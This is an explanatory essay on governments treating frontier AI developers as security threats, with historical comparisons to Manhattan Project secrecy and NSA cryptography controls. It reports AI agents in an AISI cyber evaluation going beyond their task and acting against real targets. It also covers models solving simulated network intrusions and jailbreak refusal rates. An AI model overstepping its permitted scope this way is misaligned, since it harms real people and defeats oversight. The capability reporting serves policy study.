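# When a government treats an AI developer as a national-security threat

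## Why a government may see an AI developer as a security threat, and what it can do

A frontier AI developer is a company or team that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, and DeepSeek is the best known in China. The most valuable thing such a developer owns is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are stored in files that anyone with a copy can use to run the model.

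For most of their short history, AI developers dealt with governments over privacy, copyright and tax, much as other software firms did. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts as a risk to the military supply chain, and in June an export order took two of the company's models offline. How far a government can go in restricting a developer, and how much damage that does, depends on what the government fears and what the developer cannot operate without.

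### What a developer depends on

A few companies, led by Nvidia, design the chips that train large models, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. The largest AI systems can draw a gigawatt or more of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, so the data centers that house them are hard to hide. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that governments could track data centers under construction much as they track uranium enrichment.

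OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing from cloud providers that are also their investors. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic. Amazon also sells chips to Anthropic, so part of its investment comes back as revenue. Grogan's larger claim, that the business of training frontier models is finished, is disputable, but the two developers' dependence on these companies is clear. A government that pressured Amazon alone would be pressuring a supplier of Anthropic's chips and servers that is also one of its big shareholders.

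The remaining dependencies are staff, customers and the law. American labs recruit heavily from abroad, so a rule about foreign nationals can deprive them of staff. Customers bring in the revenue that investors want to see, and some of the largest customers do government work themselves. Every developer is also based in a country whose courts enforce its contracts and whose police can enter its offices, and if it moves, it becomes subject to another country's courts and police.

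### Six reasons for alarm

Officials have six reasons to worry about an AI developer. Its model can help attackers, be stolen, or escape its operators' control. The armed forces can come to depend on a supplier that may refuse them. The owners can gain power that rivals the state's, and the team can have ties to a foreign country.

Distinguishing these concerns matters because addressing one can make another worse. If a developer shares a powerful model with many companies to help them repair their software, thieves have more places to steal it from. If the developer keeps the model to itself, its owners alone decide who benefits.

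Developers themselves have supplied some of the alarming language about AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians argue against regulation by presenting AI as a race between nations. OpenAI, for instance, warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." The same language can equally be used to argue for government control. An official who has heard for years that a lab's models will decide a contest with China is unlikely to treat that lab as an ordinary vendor.

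### How well models can attack computer networks

The best public measurements of the danger from attackers come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization in the British government's technology department. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

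In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and had also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview improved from 3 to 6 without a change of name, so a government that watches only for new product names can miss a jump in capability.

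AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long each task would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI cannot tell from this set of tasks where the two newest models' limit lies, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the models solved nearly all of them.

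So AISI spent five months building a harder test, a network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike earlier tests, in which the designers had planted a chain of weaknesses, Zero Energy had no deliberate weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of the country's signals intelligence agency, helped to review its design. The models had no login credentials, and their only goal was to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which an attacker can use to take over those systems.

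On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run at 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra's at 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

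Some serious caveats affect how much this should worry a minister. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, so the test mostly measures what happens after entry. One of Windows' stronger protections was off. Automatic protection software was running, but no security staff were watching, and that may be the largest gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, barely above its predecessor's 51%. Irregular judged the model a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Together, the two evaluations suggest that the models are very good at attacking networks but still rather poor at avoiding detection.

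The National Cyber Security Centre interpreted the result similarly. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely," that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported his remark that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks.

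AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which restrict the public's use of this capability. OpenAI says that in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, Astra still fails to refuse about one request in twelve. Such safeguards also do little once a comparable model is free to download. Haigh, citing AISI, said that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail the frontier by four to six months, and expected Astra's level of skill to be openly available during 2027.

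The same centre expects an AI-powered attack on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and thinks China is best placed to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Defenders benefit from these models too. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, R&D World reported. A government therefore has reason to keep the model from its enemies and to get it to its own banks and power companies, and it needs the developer for both.

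Some of the evidence against a developer comes from its own disclosures. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the level it calls Critical. A model can meet that definition by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A lab that discloses such a finding gives the government a reason to act that a less open lab would withhold.

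### Theft, escape, refusal, private power and foreign ties

A thief who copies the weights gets a model without the developer's monitoring and account checks, and with time and skill can train away its refusals. AISI's December test, run with the safeguards off, fairly represents the model the thief would then have. Once weights leak, the developer cannot recall them. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on an internet forum, and copies have circulated ever since. Even if open models would catch up within half a year, theft deprives defenders of those months to find and repair their weak points.

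Developers can lose control of an AI system even if nobody steals or misuses it. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents (models that take actions by themselves) in one of its own cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to mirror what an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access on real targets. AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most evaluation work by October. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said of this and similar incidents elsewhere that detection after the fact would not be enough. The operator in this case was a government body, so the danger remains even when the state is in charge.

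A government may also fear that a company will withdraw or restrict a model its military depends on. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon could find other suppliers for that work. A model that planners and analysts use every day is harder to replace, and a commander cannot renegotiate a company's terms of use in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon cited this fear as its reason for excluding Anthropic, and Grogan sees the decision as a refusal to leave military AI to the discretion of private companies.

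A government may also see a threat in the power of the companies that own AI models. When Anthropic held back Mythos from general release, it chose roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, that could use the model to look for software flaws. According to R&D World, they found more than 10,000 serious flaws that were previously unknown. A private company had decided whose software would get the best inspection first, a kind of choice that governments are used to making. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $380 billion eleven months later, which adds to the impression that it is a rival to the government, though an unusual one because it rents its servers.

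Foreign ties are the oldest of the six worries and the easiest to explain to voters. The US Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked DeepSeek on government devices, several states have restricted it, and a bill in Congress would bar federal agencies from using models tied to foreign adversaries. The concern is partly about a foreign developer's loyalties and partly about what its home government could force it to do. American labs face milder suspicion over their foreign staff and investors.

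### The state's tools, from mildest to harshest

1. Requests and voluntary testing. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A request like this acts on the developer's need for goodwill in its legal home, where it will later want contracts, permits and a friendly hearing.

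2. Investigation. An agency or a legislative committee demands documents and testimony. It need not prove anything to do damage, because customers and investors dislike uncertainty and senior staff lose months to lawyers.

3. Exclusion from contracts. The state stops buying and may order its contractors to stop too. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, covers both prime contractors and subcontractors, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, so the measure acts on private customers who want to keep their own government business.

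4. Export licensing. The government requires permission before a controlled item or technology goes abroad or to a foreign person, sometimes through an "is informed" letter, a notice addressed to one named company. Against a domestic developer this acts on foreign customers and foreign staff; against a developer abroad it acts on the supply of chips.

5. Compelled production. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. It acts on computing capacity and on the developer's legal home, since a company under US jurisdiction cannot simply decline. Congress had factories in mind, and whether the act could make a developer remove a model's refusals is an open question.

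6. Secrecy orders. Under a law of 1951 the US government can forbid an inventor to publish or disclose an invention described in a patent application. An order of this type acts on staff, customers and investors together, because a lab cannot sell what it may not show and researchers tend to leave places where they cannot publish.

7. Seizure. The state takes the weights, the data centers or the company itself. This acts on the legal home and on everything physical, but it does not reach the staff, who can resign.

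These measures are ranked by legal force, but a stronger one does not necessarily do more damage. A letter restricting exports can hurt a company more than a production order that pays it for its work.

### Why a court victory can come too late

A developer can sue over most of these measures, but it then faces judicial deference, the practice of courts accepting the executive's judgment on national security unless it is plainly unreasonable or unlawful. Judges have practical reasons to defer, since they seldom see all the intelligence, are not responsible for the military operation in question, and could cause deaths by wrongly overruling the executive. As a result, a weak government case can look much like a strong one to a judge if both are plausible.

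The federal appeals court in Washington applied the practice to Anthropic on September 25, 2026. It required only that the Pentagon's finding be reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favor, Steptoe reports. The court also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow some steps FASCSA requires before an exclusion was harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

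Even a developer that wins in court may not get back what it lost. On August 27, a federal court in California permanently blocked a parallel order against Anthropic that rested on a different law, 177 days after the Pentagon's decision of March 3. By a count that R&D World cites, a leading lab released a new frontier model about every 49 days in 2026, so the case lasted long enough for three new models. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. A court can suspend an order at the start of a case, but it then has to weigh the same security claim with less of the record available. A government with several legal powers can also use them at the same time, and it then needs to win on only one of them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

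### Dangerous, disobedient or disliked

All seven tools work equally well against a developer that endangers the public and one that has only displeased a minister. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the government's concern would end if the company agreed to its demands. If AI agents have escaped a test environment, or a rival's spies are trying to steal the model's weights, a contract won't remove the danger, and the developer has to improve its safeguards and security. If the company refuses to permit some use of its model, agreeing would resolve the complaint, so the government's problem is the developer's disobedience. If the government objects to what the developer says in public, it only dislikes the developer, and there may be no agreement that would satisfy it.

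The government has a good objection to this test. A model that stops working in the middle of an operation can get people killed whether its maker is a saboteur or a conscientious objector. Refusals also don't always come from contract terms. Training can make a model refuse unexpectedly, and the Pentagon produced evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later fixed those problems, but an official could reasonably worry about new ones.

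However, a government that finds a supplier unreliable can buy elsewhere. A security designation goes further by extending the dispute to other companies that had no complaint. It also doesn't stop the developer from selling a model that really is dangerous to everyone else.

US law does not settle the question, since the two statutes the Pentagon used define the risk differently. The one at issue in California covers what an "adversary" might do to a sensitive system, while FASCSA covers what "any person" might do. The appeals court read this broader wording as not requiring hostile intent, with one judge dissenting. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, as a result, a power people associate with hostile or compromised suppliers may now reach domestic companies whose restrictions hinder the government. The courts also disagreed about why the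 government acted, although both were ruling on the same underlying events. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The appeals court found that the order followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy.

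## Nuclear physicists, 1939 to 1979: research taken over by the state

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it, a process called fission. If each split released two or more new neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might drive a power plant or a bomb. University scientists did this research on small budgets and published what they found. Within eight years the US government owned the plants, the bomb material and most of the patents, and a physicist could go to prison for sharing restricted information with a colleague.

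### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with no permanent job, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933 and feared what Germany might do with one. On February 2, 1939, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the fission research in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what followed from the participants' papers and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the idea with "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

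In March 1939, experiments at Columbia showed that each fission releases about two neutrons. The same month, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. Szilard's allies then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

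Joliot-Curie finally decided to publish. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. If rivals published first, the French could lose the credit and the money they needed for work on nuclear power. As far as they knew, the request also came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they believed, because of a mistaken American news release, that the main result was already public. Weart judges that the plan came "within an inch of success." That seems generous, because the plan needed every laboratory to hold back while giving each a reason to publish first. The French estimate of the number of neutrons, published on April 22, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

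Secrecy came a year later, and the physicists imposed it themselves. When Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists set up whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. A senior Columbia colleague got Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it good for slowing neutrons in a reactor. In June, after two Berkeley physicists published a step on the way to plutonium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organized a committee to screen fission papers, and journal editors cooperated.

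German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to a much scarcer material, a mistake that Fermi's figure might have corrected. It is hard to know how much the mistake mattered, since the German program had little government support and never came close to a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque. The physicists' censorship was also incomplete. In July 1940 the US Patent Office granted Fermi and his colleagues a patent on making radioactive substances. The law professor Randal Picker (2014) points out that the *New York Times* then reported that the method had been used to release energy from uranium-235.

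### How the army came to run the research

Szilard needed money as well as secrecy. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, an official history, puts the price of the graphite and uranium he wanted at about $35,000. Columbia was reluctant to pay for them, and the army and navy declined. So in July 1939 Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner drove to see Albert Einstein, who agreed to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt received it in October and appointed a committee on uranium, and modest funds followed. Szilard thought scientists should lead the work the government was now funding.

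In June 1940 a new federal body, the National Defense Research Committee, took over the uranium work and began signing contracts with universities and companies. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush, absorbed the committee in 1941. By 1942 the project needed factories, which no university could build, so it passed to the Army Corps of Engineers. General Leslie Groves took command that September, and the physicists now worked for contractors whose only customer was the army.

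The government also took control of patents on the research it funded. Under many early contracts, a university or company could keep the title to an invention and give the government a license. In the summer of 1942, Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as possible, according to the internal history (1946) of the Manhattan District, the army organization that built the bomb. Officials replaced the old clause with one that let a government officer alone decide who owned an invention, and backdated the change to the start of each contract. By the end of 1946, the patent staff had registered 5,600 inventions. Wellerstein explains in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that one aim was to stop scientists and contractors from using ownership to influence atomic policy.

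Groves also divided the work into compartments. Staff could discuss only what their own jobs required, which limited what any one spy could steal. As a result, almost no one except Groves and a few advisers saw the whole project. If a scientist objected to a decision, Groves and his advisers could reply, often correctly, that the scientist did not have the facts.

### Groves against Szilard

Szilard told many people that he objected to the compartments. In October 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked, tried to move him out, and Groves feared that Szilard would leave with everything he knew. On October 28 Groves drafted a letter for the secretary of war to send to the attorney general. The letter, printed in *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015), called Szilard an "enemy alien" and asked the attorney general to intern him for the rest of the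 war. Hungary was at war with the United States, so the label had a legal basis, and Groves did not need to accuse him of a crime. According to the Department of Energy, a hasty telegram from Compton kept the letter from being sent.

Groves had agents follow Szilard instead. When security officials recommended stopping in June 1943, he refused, reasoning that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. He had reason to worry, since Szilard knew a great deal and Soviet spies were working inside the project. But the surveillance found nothing. Gene Dannen, who has collected documents on Szilard, objected in a reply to Wellerstein that Groves's security force caught none of the spies. Wellerstein credits Groves with restraint. William Lanouette, Szilard's biographer, disagreed, noting that Groves recalled going to the secretary of war's office to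 try to have Szilard interned.

The patent dispute gave Groves a simpler way to put pressure on Szilard, who had worked on chain reactions before the government funded the research. Szilard hoped that owning the inventions would give him a say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign over his rights or leave, and Szilard signed in 1943 for $15,417.60. When he later asked for more, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had replaced the army, answered that his own lawyer had advised him during the negotiations. That was a fair legal reply, but a lawyer could do little for him when refusing to sign meant being excluded from the work.

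Fermi's group also had trouble getting paid. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) recounts that Fermi and Emilio Segrè knew the bomb project had made their prewar patent on slow neutrons far more valuable, but feared that explaining why to the businessman who managed the patent would violate the Espionage Act. In 1945 Bush agreed on a price of about $900,000. The inventors received $300,000 in 1953.

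### The Franck Report and the petition

Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944 he urged Bush to speed up the work, arguing that the public would never accept the sacrifices peace required unless it saw what atomic weapons could do. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, he had changed his mind. On June 11 he and six colleagues, led by the physicist James Franck, signed a report to the War Department. They argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place would start an arms race that only international control could stop.

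Franck took the report to Washington, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away. Compton left it with an aide, along with a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. A few days later, four senior scientists chosen by the government, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, advised Stimson's committee that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

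On July 17 Szilard and 69 others signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). They asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition went through Compton and Groves, and neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

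While Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves was looking for evidence against him. Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser and Szilard's former employer at Oxford, in a letter that Dannen reproduces in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Army files also contain lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date a signer left the project. Dannen infers in notes to the petition that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. According to the Department of Energy, Szilard lost his chance of a job at the new Argonne National Laboratory largely because of Groves's influence.

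Officials failed to keep the petition secret. Szilard declassified it in 1945 with the Manhattan District's approval, and the District then asked him to make it secret again. He told the Atomic Energy Commission in 1956 that he could not do so because he had already given copies to friends and kept no record of who had them.

### Restricted data

Congress made the wartime controls permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The law gave the new commission ownership of fissionable material and created a category called restricted data. This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided could safely be published. Unlike an ordinary government secret, which an official must decide to classify, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen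 works it out at home. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret." Section 11 of the *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585*, revoked patents that were useful only for atomic weapons or for making their material, and provided compensation for the holders.

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies under license but kept the rule on restricted data. The rule affected Szilard's own papers. In 1956 the commission returned many of them but classified parts of notes he had written in 1944 for a talk with Bush, including a set about the psychological situation of the scientists. According to Szilard, nobody had classified those notes before, and commission staff marked the secret passages with paper clips.

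### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

A law that makes a whole subject secret also gives the government power over careers, because nobody can work on that subject without a security clearance. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his ties to Communists before and during the war, including a charge that he had told security officers a false story in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continuing to oppose it after Truman decided in January 1950 to pursue it.

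In the spring of 1954, a three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority dropped the hydrogen bomb charge and relied on his associations and defects of character.

The government had a case, since Oppenheimer admitted the lie and Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the rules then in force. But the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the board read documents that his lawyers could not see. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

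### The hydrogen bomb article

The first major court test of born secrecy against the press came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had used public sources, interviews and factory visits to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government sued, arguing that the article contained restricted data even if each fact in it was public somewhere. In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He recognized that stopping a magazine from printing was serious, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

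While the magazine appealed, it emerged that the government had left reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. On September 16 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case the next day. The magazine, which had been kept from publishing the article for six months, ran it in the November issue. Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret.

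### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of the army's power over the physicists came from conditions that AI developers do not face, although the nuclear case appeals to people who want a government AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Szilard could not raise $35,000 without the state, but frontier AI developers raise billions from investors and earn more from customers. Officials therefore have little leverage over them by threatening to withhold research funds. The state was also the only lawful buyer of an atomic bomb, whereas an AI model has a mass market. If the government made a model secret, it would take a working product away from hospitals, banks and software firms, many of which would object. It would also have to decide who paid for the next model.

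The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is hardest to make for materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either took factories on a scale that only governments could afford, so a reader of Morland's article still lacked the material for a bomb. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent, because they are scarce and a government can track them. But chip controls are most effective before training finishes, since stolen weights will run on commercially available hardware. A government therefore has a stronger reason to guard model weights than it had to stop a magazine article. The case for treating all AI research as born secret is much weaker, because much of that research is already public and foreign laboratories can continue it.

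Joliot-Curie's reasons for refusing to withhold results apply better to AI. A developer asked to withhold a result also has to wonder whether its competitors will do the same, and it has investors to satisfy and a reputation to protect. The government may have less power over individuals than it did in 1942. Groves could make Szilard choose between his patents and his work because no one else in the country was building a bomb. An AI researcher who loses a clearance can no longer do classified work, but can still join a rival company and train much the same kind of model.

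## Cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1977 to 1999

A mathematician on a university salary can work on cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, with just paper and a computer. The US government therefore had less to withhold from the cryptographers of the 1970s than it had from Szilard, who needed uranium and graphite. Until the 1970s the field had belonged mostly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. Over the next two decades the government tried to control cryptography through patent secrecy, influence over grants, voluntary review and export licensing. Cryptographers were free to publish almost from the start, but software companies didn't get permission to sell strong encryption widely abroad until 1999.

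### How two strangers can share a secret

Older ciphers use one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the two parties must exchange the key safely beforehand. They might send it by courier, which is practical for an embassy but not for a shop with a million customers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford showed how two people could agree on a secret key even if others were tapping the line.

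The method works with remainders. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 11 and 2. Alice secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, and sends 8. Bob secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11, and sends the remainder, 5. Alice then raises Bob's 5 to the power of 3, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 4. Each divides the result by 11 and gets a remainder of 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper would have to work out the secret powers from the numbers sent. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows how to do it in a practical time on an ordinary computer when the number used in place of 11 is hundreds of digits long.

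In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT designed RSA, an encryption system in which each user has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy of their report on it.

The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or would learn from the new research that their own ciphers were weak. It also worried about American codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains that the government was still using some encoding machines from shortly after the Second World War and was designing others to last until 2030. A published discovery could shorten the machines' working lives by decades.

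Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director in the summer of 1977, was puzzled that academics cared about cryptography, since he knew of almost no buyers of encryption besides governments and drug dealers. He went to California to ask the researchers, who told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. Hellman had already argued in a memo that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security.

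### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that articles on encryption fell under the rules for exporting weapons and that the institute and its authors could face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Meyer had written on Inman's first day in the job, so Inman probably had nothing to do with the letter.

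Meyer argued that a journal with foreign readers carries its contents abroad. Hellman later told an audience that by publishing, "we are in some sense exporting plans for implements of war." He recalled that the penalty was about five years in jail, according to Math with Bad Drawings' *The Professor vs. the NSA* (2017). Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid so that he wouldn't interfere with its work, but its staff would not tell him.

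Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that Hellman could lawfully publish. The rules on classified information did not cover this research, and a prosecution under the arms export law would need a broad reading of "export" that might not survive a First Amendment challenge. He promised that the university would defend Hellman, but warned that Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. Schwartz also advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. On October 10, Hellman presented their papers at Cornell while they stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

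### Secrecy orders on private inventions

Inventors who wanted patents were easier to control because they had to bring their work to the government. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. He risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason and no end date, and did not tell him whether he could appeal.

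The act lets an agency ask for such an order whenever it judges that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security." The Federation of American Scientists notes that this is a lower standard than the one for classifying a government document. Unlike the Manhattan Project's patent clauses, the act also applies to people who never took government money.

Three engineers in Seattle received a similar secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler. The Patent Office told them the army was responsible, but Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that government files later showed that the army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was behind the order. The engineers took their story to *Science*, which ran it in September 1978.

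Protest got the secrecy orders lifted faster than a lawsuit would have. Officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October, after wide press coverage. But these were exceptions, and Congress left the government's power to impose such orders in place. In fiscal year 2014 the government imposed 97 new secrecy orders and rescinded 22.

### Voluntary review, grants and standards

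Inman first wanted a law on cryptographic research similar to the restricted-data rules for atomic research. An internal NSA history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs called the bill "dead on arrival," because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon limits on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. So Inman turned to persuasion.

In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a nine-member group of academics, administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered but rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because its members had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. It proposed instead that authors send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and an author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, but neither the author nor the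 journal would have to comply.

Davida alone dissented. He thought nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. That fear was reasonable, but the system stayed voluntary. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The workload was manageable because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency still worried that a major breakthrough would slip into print during the review. The arrangement lasted about a decade before it "fell apart," as Inman put it, when the uses of cryptography multiplied.

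The agency also tried to influence research through grants. The National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, had agreed in 1977 to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment but would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Adleman and Rivest and invited them to seek NSA support instead. Adleman feared that the agency's money would make his work secret. The foundation funded both men, though Adleman's grant required him to withhold for up to 60 days any result that might need classifying, while officials reviewed it.

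Technical standards gave the NSA more lasting influence, because companies were reluctant to use ciphers the government had not approved. When IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely, the agency pressed it to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. This reduced the number of keys an attacker had to search by a factor of 256. In 1979 Inman publicly called the charge of tampering "totally false." Corrigan-Gibbs, citing declassified documents, judges his statements misleading if not incorrect.

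### PGP and the Clipper chip

Export licensing gave the government much more control over products than over papers. A company that wanted to sell the same software everywhere had to make its encryption weak enough to get an export license, so customers in the United States often got the weak version too.

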